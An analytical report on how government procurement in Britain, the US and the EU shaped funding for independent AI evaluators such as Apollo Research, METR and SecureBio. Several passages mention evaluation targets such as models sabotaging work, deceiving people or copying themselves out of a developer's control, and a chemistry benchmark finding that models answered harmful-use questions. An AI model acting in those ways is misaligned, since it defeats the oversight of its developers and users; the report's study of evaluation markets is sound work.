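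Rethink Priorities makes a far bigger difference to new evaluators' share of the test-building money. It is an established research charity that also acts as a fiscal sponsor, receiving money and signing contracts for projects that are not yet legal entities, and one of those projects may have done the work. If new evaluators did all the work under its name, their share rises to between 46% and 58%, but if its own long-serving researchers did it, the share stays below 10%. Most of that difference comes from the July 2025 contract, so even the higher figure is not evidence that government money was available to founders in 2023 or 2024.

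Subcontracting could also mean that money counted in one row went to a supplier in another. Deloitte expected to pass on 9% of its £950,000 contract, about £85,000, to laboratories it didn't name. Capgemini was to agree its subcontractors with the institute for each piece of work, and none of their names are public. Faculty named two subcontractors for its safeguards survey, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, but didn't say what it would pay them. A new evaluator could have earned a fair amount this way without appearing in any notice, but it would have had no public reference for the work.

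The shift from specialist to consultancy between the rows may be smaller than it looks. The institute hired Gryphon for its biosecurity expertise in January 2024, and from July the chemistry and biology contracts went to Deloitte, which may have bought Gryphon's business in between. The notices list Gryphon as a Maryland company and Deloitte as the London partnership, and mention no link between them, so they neither confirm nor rule out a purchase. If Deloitte did buy the business, it could have won the contracts with the help of the same biologists the institute had earlier called irreplaceable, and the shift would be mostly a change of owner.

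## What the US institute offered outside evaluators

The US institute made its first known award for outside evaluations on 14 August 2025, two years after the British government first hired Trail of Bits. By then the institute was 21 months old and had changed its name. Before that summer, it had offered outside evaluators a consortium to join and given one company an official role, but there is no public record of it paying anyone for tests.

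The US institute had little money to pay outside evaluators. Congress allowed it "up to $10 million" for the 2024 fiscal year, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called a "down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. That money also had to cover the institute's work on standards and on authenticating AI-generated content. A tenth of it, $1 million, would have funded the hypothetical evaluator with costs of £1.5 million a year for about six months.

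### The consortium

NIST (2023) invited organizations to join the consortium on 2 November 2023, the day after Harris announced the institute. Applicants sent a letter of interest, and those NIST accepted signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside body do research together. Federal law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, so NIST could not pay members for taking part.

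The members of the institute's consortium were the ones who contributed resources. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, any interested organization could take part if it had expertise, products, data or models to offer. NIST also asked for infrastructure and for space to host researchers and conferences. A small evaluator could realistically offer only expertise, in the form of its staff's time.

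In return, members had a say in the guidelines and could join task groups alongside government scientists. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were also members, so a new evaluator might have met people there who could later give it access to a model. By NIST's count, more than 280 organizations eventually belonged, so a foundation would have learned very little about an unknown team's quality from its membership.

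The terms have barely changed since. When NIST relaunched the group in May 2026 as the NIST AI Consortium, it again asked for letters of interest and CRADAs, and filled places first come, first served (NIST, 2026). It also restarted a task group on chemical and biological security, which had evidently stopped work. An evaluator that had joined for that task group would have lost most of the benefit while it was inactive.

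### Scale AI, the "authorized" evaluator

In February 2025 the institute gave a much more exclusive role to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers. Scale AI became the institute's first third-party evaluator "authorized to assess AI models on its behalf", in the words of FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

Scale AI's "authorized" status gave it no power to make developers cooperate, and nobody needed a license to test a model. The government would help write the tests and lend its name to them. As Scale described the plan, its research lab and the institute would write the tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have Scale test a model once and decide whether to share the results with the safety institutes of ten countries. The institute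 would use evaluation data in its work on standards.

Scale did not say who would pay for the tests. The institute could not pay Scale under their cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), so the money would have to come from the developers or Scale itself. Scale compared the tests to college readiness tests, which American students usually pay to take, but it mentioned no fee. If developers did pay, they would be paying a company that already wanted to sell them training data, which would put its independence as an evaluator in doubt.

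Scale argued that the arrangement would save governments the cost of building their own testing operations, which it thought would struggle to keep up with demand. It promised details "in the coming weeks" for companies that wanted to take part. No developer is publicly known to have used the service.

The first joint test, DualChem, took 20 months. Scale published it in October 2026 as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government picked chemistry after Scale asked which national security subject to start with. The original announcement, by contrast, had mentioned mathematics and coding tests.

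Scale ran about 30 frontier models through DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. More worryingly, models didn't refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, though Scale's researchers had expected them to. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale did this testing itself, and FedScoop doesn't report that any developer submitted a model.

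Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in any subject the government cared about. That sounds like a sales pitch, and it makes the joint project look partly like a free demonstration. A company with a large training-data business can afford to work for 20 months in the hope of later contracts, but a founder with six months of funding can't, so this kind of partnership favors organizations that can survive without the government's help. Scale's lab had already worked on evaluations since 2023, well before the agreement.

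The Department of Defense, by contrast, did pay Scale, giving it a one-year contract in 2024 to develop a way of testing the department's large language models. A military buyer mainly wants to know whether a model will do a job reliably, not whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. The contract is therefore not evidence of a market for frontier safety testing, although the two kinds of testing require some of the same skills.

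CAISI later made a similar agreement with OpenMined, one of the British Taskforce's early partners. NIST's *Announcement* describes planned joint research on testing models while keeping the model, the data or the questions secret. That could eventually help small evaluators get access, since a developer might agree to a test that reveals nothing else about its model. But the agreement was another CRADA, so OpenMined got no money from the institute for the work.

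### The first purchases

The institute began looking for suppliers in January 2025, when it issued a notice asking who could build tests of models' hacking abilities. OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought* reproduced the notice. Such notices are market research, in which companies describe what they can do and the government then decides whether to buy anything.

A second notice, from NIST (2025) in March, came closest to the new evaluators' specialties. NIST asked about tests of whether models could write software and do AI research, and whether they could sabotage that work, deceive people or copy themselves out of a company's control. METR and Apollo had worked on these problems for years. But the notice was a bad fit for anyone just starting out, because NIST required experience assessing frontier models and technical staff with three to five years in AI. It also asked for details of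 each respondent's federal supplier registration, which it warned could take several weeks to obtain, and gave respondents ten days to reply. No known contract followed.

Chemistry and biology did lead to an award. In April the institute announced a competition for work on an "as needed basis". The solicitation warned bidders that NIST could cancel the competition if it didn't get the approvals it still needed under the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Bidders would then have to absorb their own costs.

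The approvals evidently came through. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) named five winners in August:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large research non-profit founded in the 1920s
- Deloitte Consulting, part of the same international network as the firm that won the British chemistry and biology contracts
- Frontier Design Group, of Alexandria, Virginia
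- SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts
- Signature Science, a scientific consultancy owned by the Southwest Research Institute

Each of the five suppliers got a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for future work so that the buyer can order quickly. The agreement doesn't oblige the buyer to order anything. A supplier earns money only when it receives a task order, and four of the five could in principle have gone the whole first year without one.

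The agreements began on 18 August 2025 with a one-year term that could be extended by up to four years. NIST published a ceiling of $3 million and called it the "total" value, which suggests that all five suppliers share it. If they do, and NIST divides the work equally over five years, each supplier could earn at most $120,000 a year, or about 6% of the invented evaluator's costs. If each supplier has its own $3 million ceiling, the maximum rises to $600,000 a year, or about 30% of those costs, but neither amount is guaranteed.

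SecureBio did receive an order. Federal Compass' *Commerce Award*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, records $331,800 committed on 17 October 2025. It is the only order under these agreements with a known value. Four days later Signature Science (2025) announced its own selection, describing the agreement's ceiling and the services it would offer but mentioning no order. The company had launched its AI safety service in 2023, and said that concern about misuse had prompted both agencies like NIST and AI developers to seek out scientists. Government interest, along with demand from private customers, may therefore have helped bring this established consultancy into evaluation, but that happened two years before the agreement.

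The institute's largest known purchase was a set of tasks for assessing the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models. HigherGov, another contract database, lists an order worth up to $2,095,338 for Analygence, a Maryland company, to develop them between September 2025 and August 2026. About a quarter of the way through that period, NIST had committed $813,700. NIST reserved the competition for small businesses but ran it under an existing cybersecurity contract, so only companies that already had a place on that contract could bid, and two did. A new evaluator could have taken part only as a subcontractor, and HigherGov lists no subcontracts.

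| Date | Outside body | Work | Money from the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | Consortium, eventually over 280 members | Guidelines and shared research | None |
| February 2025 | Scale AI | Jointly written tests | None |
| August 2025 | Five holders of ordering agreements | Chemistry and biology tests | Ceiling of $3 million, with no guaranteed orders |
| September 2025 | Analygence | Hacking tasks | Up to $2.1 million, of which $813,700 committed |
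| October 2025 | SecureBio | Order under its agreement | $331,800 |
| After June 2025 | OpenMined | Methods for confidential testing | None |

The two orders commit about $1.1 million in total, or $2.4 million if Analygence's ran to its full value (£0.9 million to £1.9 million at $1.30 to the pound). The British contracts for tests and closely related research came to at least £8.9 million, so the US institute's known spending was between a tenth and a fifth of the UK institute's. The American records may be missing orders, which would explain the gap in spending more easily than the gap in timing.

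Some of the institute's later demand was for computing, which cloud providers sell. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* reported that CAISI was looking for companies to run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so it could evaluate the models.

### A new administration and more testing agreements

The institute remained interested in outside suppliers after the change of administration. It made its first known award ten weeks after dropping "safety" from its name.

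But the institute's main agreements were still with developers. Under the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies, but NIST announced no role for private evaluators. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presented as expanded collaborations, also provided for testing before release. Axios reported that CAISI would do the evaluations and that it had renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's priorities. No paid role for an outside evaluator appears in the public accounts. CAISI might need to buy more test questions now that it has more models to test, but that would be an indirect effect, and no such purchase is known.

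A stronger push came in September 2026, when President Trump published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, described its commitments as voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, wrote that independent audits were a central part of the accord and that the United States was keeping a self-regulatory framework. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. This is the closest the federal government has come to requiring frontier AI developers to hire outside evaluators.

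It is already hard to tell how much the accord changed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI presented this as keeping its promises under the accord. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, pointed out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Altman made that pledge 17 days before the accord, in response to a similar one by Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought the November agreements fell short of it. Given those dates, competition between the two developers may explain the new work at least as well as the White House accord does.

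The accord also leaves the hiring to the companies. The day before Trump published it, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that AI safety claims relied entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they had selected. A promise to hire auditors creates more business for those vendors without changing who selects them. The accord also came too late to have influenced anyone who founded an evaluation organization in 2023.

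### American founders without an American buyer

Several American evaluators, including METR, Palisade Research, Transluce, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, started work before late 2025, when the US institute is first known to have bought a test. This suggests that purchases by founders' own governments were not the main cause of new evaluators.

That is good evidence against the idea that government contracts drew in new evaluators, but a simple count of evaluators in each country overstates its strength. The United States has most of the leading developers and more AI researchers, investors and wealthy foundations than Britain, so it would probably have produced more evaluators even if British contracts had been very effective.

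Suppose the US had ten times as many potential founders as the UK, and that they were equally likely to act. Five new American evaluators would then imply an expected 0.5 in Britain, and Apollo alone would be twice that. This would be weak evidence that British demand had an effect, because one organization is too few to estimate a rate and Apollo's founder says he made his decision before the British government had announced any money. The comparison does show that evaluators could appear without a domestic buyer, but not how many more would have appeared with one.

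A better defense of purchased demand is that American organizations could sell abroad, as three did. By January 2024 the British government had signed contracts with Trail of Bits, Gryphon Scientific and FutureHouse, all American, that eventually came to about £1.45 million. That is within the range of everything the US institute is known to have committed by the end of 2025, and the British contracts came more than a year and a half earlier. Britain was the better customer for these three. Pattern Labs, an Israeli company, had a British contract within months of its reported founding, so new foreign companies were evidently eligible. An American founder who knew about these deals could have planned to sell to the British government.

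SecureBio won work from the European Commission after its contract with CAISI. SecureBio (2026) mentioned the American contract in the first paragraph of its announcement, so it clearly thought that working for one government would impress other readers. Whether the contract impressed the Commission is unknown.

The American organizations that sold to the British government were mostly not the new American evaluators. Trail of Bits and Gryphon were established firms, and FutureHouse mainly built AI for biology. Palisade, Transluce, Gray Swan and Haize Labs don't appear among the named suppliers in the British notices. They might have worked as subcontractors, or have bid and lost. They might also have started in the hope of British contracts that never came, in which case demand would have drawn them in without paying them. But that explanation needs evidence that the founders were thinking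 about a foreign government's procurement, and for Palisade, the best documented of the four, the known prompt was Meta's release of Llama 2-Chat.

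## What EU law requires, and what the European Commission has bought

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but not to hire outside evaluators. The expectation of outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can decline to sign. The European Commission has also bought evaluation work, through a tender worth about €9 million. Evaluators might therefore earn money in Europe from developers or from their regulator, though perhaps not easily from both.

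### What the Act itself asks for

Under Article 55 of the Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk (the company that puts it on the market) must evaluate the model with standardized, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and document the results. It must also assess and reduce the risks the model poses to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not require outside testers. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, mentions outside testing, but only as an alternative to internal testing. A provider can therefore meet the testing requirement by testing its models thoroughly with its own staff.

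The Act also leaves open how much testing is enough, and the answer largely determines how much work evaluators can sell. In February 2026 the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) presented research by the AI Office and the Commission's in-house scientists on how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without overburdening providers. The Commission acknowledged that the answer was "not straightforward".

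A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with these duties. Most of the leading developers signed in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory that ignored the Code's provisions on outside testing would lose its easiest way to prove compliance, but the Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act.

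The AI Office can also evaluate models itself under Article 92, either when a provider's documents don't settle whether it is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf, from a scientific panel set up under the Act or from elsewhere, and can demand access to the model for them. It doesn't have to appoint anyone, so Article 92 doesn't guarantee evaluators any work.

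The experts must also be independent of AI providers. An organization that OpenAI pays to test its models might therefore be unable to test them for the Commission. A new evaluator could have to choose early between working for the Commission and working for developers, which have more money.

### What Appendix 3.5 requires

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers outside testing. By default, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, and the Code specifies four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. A provider might therefore need a biosecurity group for the first and a team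 like Apollo's for loss of control.

There are two exemptions, and either is enough.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know enough about the earlier model and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes the provider knows enough if it built the model itself. A provider can therefore use a model from early 2025 as its reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

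The provider then has to compare the new model with the reference model, and three conditions must hold. The provider must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that would make the new one materially more dangerous. A provider that is unsure of any measurement must leave a wide safety margin.

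The second exemption applies when the provider looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The provider must start looking early and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search, not as a minimum. A provider that finds nobody can go ahead, but it must account for the added uncertainty of having no outside test when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

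As in Soder and Oueslati's proposal, this exemption becomes much harder to claim once a qualified evaluator exists. But the Code sets no maximum price and doesn't cover cases where the only qualified evaluator is fully booked or too expensive. In those cases, a provider could presumably still argue that it had failed to appoint one.

To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The requirement for experience may make it harder for start-ups to qualify, although they can hire experienced people. The Code suggests qualifications for members of a testing team, such as a doctorate in a relevant subject, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used test. A group of generalists probably couldn't have met these, but somebody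 who left a government institute or a developer in 2025 to start an evaluator could easily have done so.

The provider has to give its evaluators suitable access, information and time. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internal activity and a version with few or no safeguards. Evaluators had been asking developers for this kind of access since 2023. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The Code also bars the provider from storing or analyzing the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission, so that it can't, for instance, train its next model on the test questions.

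Providers must supply "other resources", which the Code spells out as computing power, engineering support and adequate staffing, but this does not oblige them to pay outside evaluators a fee. For an outside team, the provider may rely on the team's own assurance that it has enough staff. METR, which accepts no money for the evaluations it lists publicly, could meet a signatory's requirement for outside evaluation without charging. The Code also asks signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their models after release, which would help a small research group a good deal but bring it no income. The Code therefore creates demand for evaluators' work more clearly than for their paid services.

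### How the drafts changed

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, was weaker on outside assessment than the final version. It asked signatories to enable independent experts to assess risks and safeguards where appropriate, which left developers a lot of room to decide when that was. The third draft, in March 2025, made outside assessment before release a separate commitment, with an exception for new models that were similarly safe to an earlier one.

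The final version kept the default but moved it to an appendix and narrowed the job. In the March draft, outsiders were to assess a model's systemic risks, and testing the model was one part of that work. In the final text, they only have to carry out the tests. Under the draft, they could have asked whether the provider was right to call a risk acceptable, which is closer to the audits that Brundage and AVERI want. Now the provider makes that judgment itself. An organization planning to sell full risk assessments would have expected a smaller market in July 2025 than in March.

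Soder and Oueslati had called for a four-week search for evaluators. The final text includes a search of 20 business days, but only as an example, and it keeps the exemption for similarly safe models, which they had opposed.

The drafting of the Code was contentious. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported in the spring of 2025 that about 1,000 people were taking part and that the Code had missed its deadline of 2 May. It also summarized an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the Code and of coordinating their complaints that it amounted to "regulatory overreach". The Commission maintained that all participants had the same opportunities. Outside testing was especially open to the complaint of overreach because the Act doesn't require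 it. If the companies did lobby against it, they failed to get it removed, and the final wording is considerably firmer than that of the first draft. The drafters mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints" but didn't say which provisions they meant.

A founder would have had little basis for hiring staff, because outside testing went from an option to a default within four months and was then scaled back somewhat in the final text.

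### A provider releases a successor

Suppose that a provider has had a model on the market since May 2025 and wants to release two new ones on 30 November 2026. One is a more capable successor and the other is a small, cheap version. It tests all three on short benchmarks, with these invented results:

| Benchmark | 2025 model | Successor | Small version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 60% | 68% | 58% |
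| Chemistry and biology | 45% | 46% | 41% |
| Hacking | 30% | 42% | 27% |
| Autonomy | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| Manipulation | 50% | 50% | 49% |

The 2025 model was on sale before the Code came out, so it can serve as the reference, provided that the company has no good reason to think it dangerous. The successor is clearly not exempt for hacking, because a 12-point improvement is more than a minor increase.

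The case for manipulation is less clear, because the successor's score hasn't changed but its general ability, which the comparison includes for every risk, has risen by eight points. On a strict reading, the provider needs outside evaluators for all four risks. It could argue that it may disregard the increase because being better at mathematics and programming doesn't make the model more manipulative. The provider initially decides this itself, but it has to report on its risk assessment to the AI Office.

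The small version scores below the reference on everything, so it should be exempt unless the company has given it weaker safeguards or expects people to use it in a new and riskier way.

The provider now has to find evaluators for the successor. To fit in 20 business days of testing before the release date, testing would have to begin on 2 November. A public call open for 20 business days would have to begin on 5 October. This schedule leaves only a weekend to choose a bidder, negotiate a contract and set up access, and no time to fix anything the evaluators discover. A provider would realistically start in August or September, when the model might not be finished.

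That timetable favors evaluators the company already knows. The Code doesn't require a public call for evaluators if the provider has already found a suitable one, so a company in a hurry will contact METR, Apollo or SecureBio. A new evaluator has the best chance of being chosen when the risk is one that the established evaluators are too busy or not qualified to assess.

The small version could also lose its exemption. If the 2025 model turns out to be unsafe and can no longer serve as a reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped, including the outside evaluation. The wording also suggests that an exempt model hasn't completed the full assessment, so it probably can't serve as the reference for the next model. If it could, a provider could release a series of slightly better models, each similarly safe to the last, without ever hiring an outside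 evaluator.

### How much work the Code could create

The drafters assumed that the Code's safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the chapter, the drafters warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would cross that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to change the threshold or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced models. Evaluators would benefit financially if hundreds of models were covered, because they would have many more customers.

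This rough estimate of the market's size again uses invented numbers. If ten providers each release two models a year that aren't exempt, and each model needs an outside test for four risks, that makes 80 tests a year. A team that spends 20 business days on each test could do about 12 a year, so the work would take six or seven teams working year-round. At €100,000 per test, the market would be worth €8 million a year.

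That market is large enough to support a handful of specialist organizations well, but not dozens. The existing evaluators could do much of the work if they expanded. The estimate would rise if tests took longer, as Apollo expects for more capable models, or if the Commission applied the threshold literally. It would fall if providers used the exemptions often or if evaluators, like METR, charged nothing.

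### The Commission's €9 million tender

In the spring of 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that the Commission's AI Office would soon look for outside contractors, with a budget of €9,080,000 in six lots. The call was open by 10 July, the day the Commission published the Code. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* gave the deadline for bids as 25 August and the source of the money as the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, put the estimated value at €9.33 million, but the values of the individual lots add up to €9,080,000.

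| Lot | Subject | Value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| 2 | Hacking | €2 million | Not known |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not known |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not known |
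| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

At €1.15 to the pound, the whole tender is worth about £7.9 million. That is close to the £8.9 million or more that the UK institute committed to tests and related research over two and a half years, and far more than the US institute is known to have spent. The tender made the Commission, which had bought almost nothing before, one of the largest public customers for this work.

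The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes similar tasks for the first five lots. Each contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause a particular kind of harm and at what point the Office should be concerned. It builds new tests that stay private to the Commission and fits existing public tests into the same scheme. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template so that the Office can assess models consistently. The contractor briefs the Office regularly on new models and incidents, and can carry out red-teaming or uplift studies when the Office needs more complicated work. The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for running difficult tests on models that act as agents.

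The private tests are the most interesting item for an evaluator. Keeping them secret stops providers from training their models on the questions, so the regulator can trust the results. But the contractor presumably can't publish the tests or sell them elsewhere, which are both ways young evaluators usually become known. The contract gives the evaluator income and a famous customer, but little work that outsiders can inspect.

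### The winners

The contractors for the first lot are mostly specialists in AI safety or biosecurity. FAR.AI was founded in 2022, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), before the British taskforce and nearly all government demand for evaluators. It contributes AI safety research and red-teaming. SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI works on risk modeling. Among the subcontractors, GovAI, a research center for AI governance, helps model threats; Nemesys Insights provides knowledge of weapons; and Equistamp does the engineering for the tests.

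SecureBio planned to adapt its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones for threats they don't cover. It also planned to have human experts take the tests, so that the Office could compare a model's score with theirs. Part of what the Commission bought in 2026 was therefore research that SecureBio had done before it had this customer, as one would expect if research gaps came before government demand. But the Commission is paying for the development of the new tests.

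SecureBio is very unlikely to have won the European Commission work on the strength of its agreement with CAISI, which started only a week before the bids were due.

The first lot pays €600,000 a year for three years, which is modest when divided among six organizations. An equal split would give each €100,000 a year, or about 6% of the £1.5 million that the hypothetical evaluator needs. FAR.AI, as the lead, probably gets more and the subcontractors less. The money could pay for an employee or two at any of them, but it couldn't be the reason the organization exists.

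Technopolis, a research and policy consultancy, fits an older pattern of public contracting. It had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) describes the new contract as building on that experience. Technopolis's partners include TNO, a large Dutch research organization, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work began in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028. It includes a toolkit for checking compliance and tests of sociotechnical risks, which are harms such as discrimination that build up as many people use a model.

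No known announcement names the winners of the lots on hacking, loss of control and software, or the lead contractor for the manipulation lot. Those four lots make up €6.08 million, or two thirds of the tender, so it is impossible to work out what share went to new evaluators. Knowing who won the loss-of-control lot would be particularly useful because it covers deception and autonomy, which Apollo and METR were founded to study.

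### Safety groups and public contracts

That summer, a consultant who helps organizations bid for EU contracts tried to interest AI safety researchers in the tender, complaining that they weren't applying for this kind of work. He wrote that new AI tenders worth millions kept going to the same consultancies, which knew how to do the paperwork but, in his view, understood little about the risks. He offered free help, and an online seminar if three or four people wanted one. At one point three did, and the seminar took place on 18 August, a week before bids were due.

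He was promoting his own business, so he had some reason to exaggerate how badly the researchers needed him. He was only partly right. A group of safety organizations won the first lot, and six of them probably did not find one another and write a bid in the final week. Some evaluators were evidently following the Commission's tenders without discussing them on public forums.

Still, the appeal suggests that most safety groups did not start in the hope of government contracts. If they had, they would already have been monitoring tenders, as consultancies do, and nobody would have needed to tell them in August 2025 that such contracts existed.

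The consultant's advice also explains why public buying rarely leads to new organizations. He thought that a group of fewer than 15 people should bid only with a partner, that one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and that any bidder needed at least one significant earlier project. A new three-person organization would be too small to bid alone and would have no such project. The realistic way in was to become a subcontractor, as Equistamp did, which is easier if the lead bidder already knows of the organization.

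### Too late for the founders of 2023

Neither the Code nor the tender could have directly influenced the people who founded organizations in 2023. The first draft of the Code came out in November 2024, and the first winners of the tender announced their contracts in February 2026.

Apollo had hoped for compulsory outside audits, but the Act, finished in 2024, required evaluation, which a company can do itself. A voluntary code with exemptions followed a year later.

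Expected EU demand more plausibly explains why organizations were founded between late 2024 and the summer of 2025, when the drafts mentioned outside assessors and, from the spring, information about the coming tender was public. But these organizations might also have been responding to Open Philanthropy's call for better evaluations, which came out in the same period and offered money much sooner.

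### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, a provider could decide how closely to follow Appendix 3.5 without risking a fine. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date.

A request for information from the AI Office first creates work for a provider's lawyers, but it can also lead providers to hire evaluators. A provider that hired an outside evaluator can send the evaluator's report, while one that claimed an exemption has to defend the claim. A company that expects to be asked about its next model may decide that hiring an evaluator costs less than defending an exemption. If the answers don't satisfy the Office, it can evaluate the model itself, and could then use the private tests and on-call red-teaming it has ordered from contractors.

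The drafters of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but only 40 of the Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. With so few people, the Office can hardly test every new frontier model in depth, so it must either rely on evaluations that providers arrange or buy more of its own. Its budget for buying evaluations is fixed for now at about €3 million a year.

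There is little sign so far that enforcement has changed what developers buy. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors in November 2026 could help it comply with Appendix 3.5, but the Code was at most one of several reasons for them, given the American accord and Altman's earlier pledge.

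## How much government money mattered to the evaluators' income

The first organizations to win Commission contracts announced them in 2026, when Apollo Research was nearly three years old and becoming a company. Until then, donors, developers and the British government had paid its staff. If government money was a small part of an evaluator's early income, it probably didn't pay for the founding, though it could still have helped the organization grow or survive a bad year.

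### What Apollo lived on

Apollo Research started on donor money, with about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the summer of 2023, it estimated that a researcher or engineer cost $150,000–250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, and generally used $200,000 in its calculations. It asked for about $600,000 to hire three more. Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume agreed to give $300,000 between them.

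Apollo had at most half of the $5–7 million it thought it could usefully spend in its first year. Because it was popular, several funders assumed that others would cover the gap, and gave less or held back. Even a modest contract would therefore have been welcome.

After its start-up grant to Apollo of about $1.5 million, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,178,700 for general support, making about $3.7 million in all. Including smaller gifts, Apollo's known donations total roughly $4.7 million.

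Apollo Research found customers within its first year. By May 2024, it had received money from seven philanthropic sources and won two commercial contracts. One was presumably its contract with the UK institute to build deception tests. The other was probably with a developer, since Apollo had also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release and advised a developer on the deception part of its safety policy. Apollo did not publish the amount of either contract.

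### Which British contracts were Apollo's

No known British notice names Apollo, probably because its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, signed on its behalf. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists "invoicing and contracting" among the charity's services to the projects it sponsors, and says the charity can employ their staff through its American or British entities. The notices name Rethink Priorities or its British subsidiary as the supplier for three contracts, worth £232,518, £545,000 and £5 million.

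The smallest contract was very probably for Apollo's work. DSIT bought sets of evaluation tasks for delivery between 8 January and 29 March 2024 (DSIT, 2024), which fits the work Apollo reported two months later. Rethink Priorities sponsored seven projects in 2023, including an insect institute and a network for consultants. Apollo was the only one whose main business was testing AI models, though Epoch, which studies trends in AI, is a conceivable alternative. DSIT's claim that nobody else could do the work also makes more sense if it was hiring specialists in AI deception rather than a charity that also studies animal welfare.

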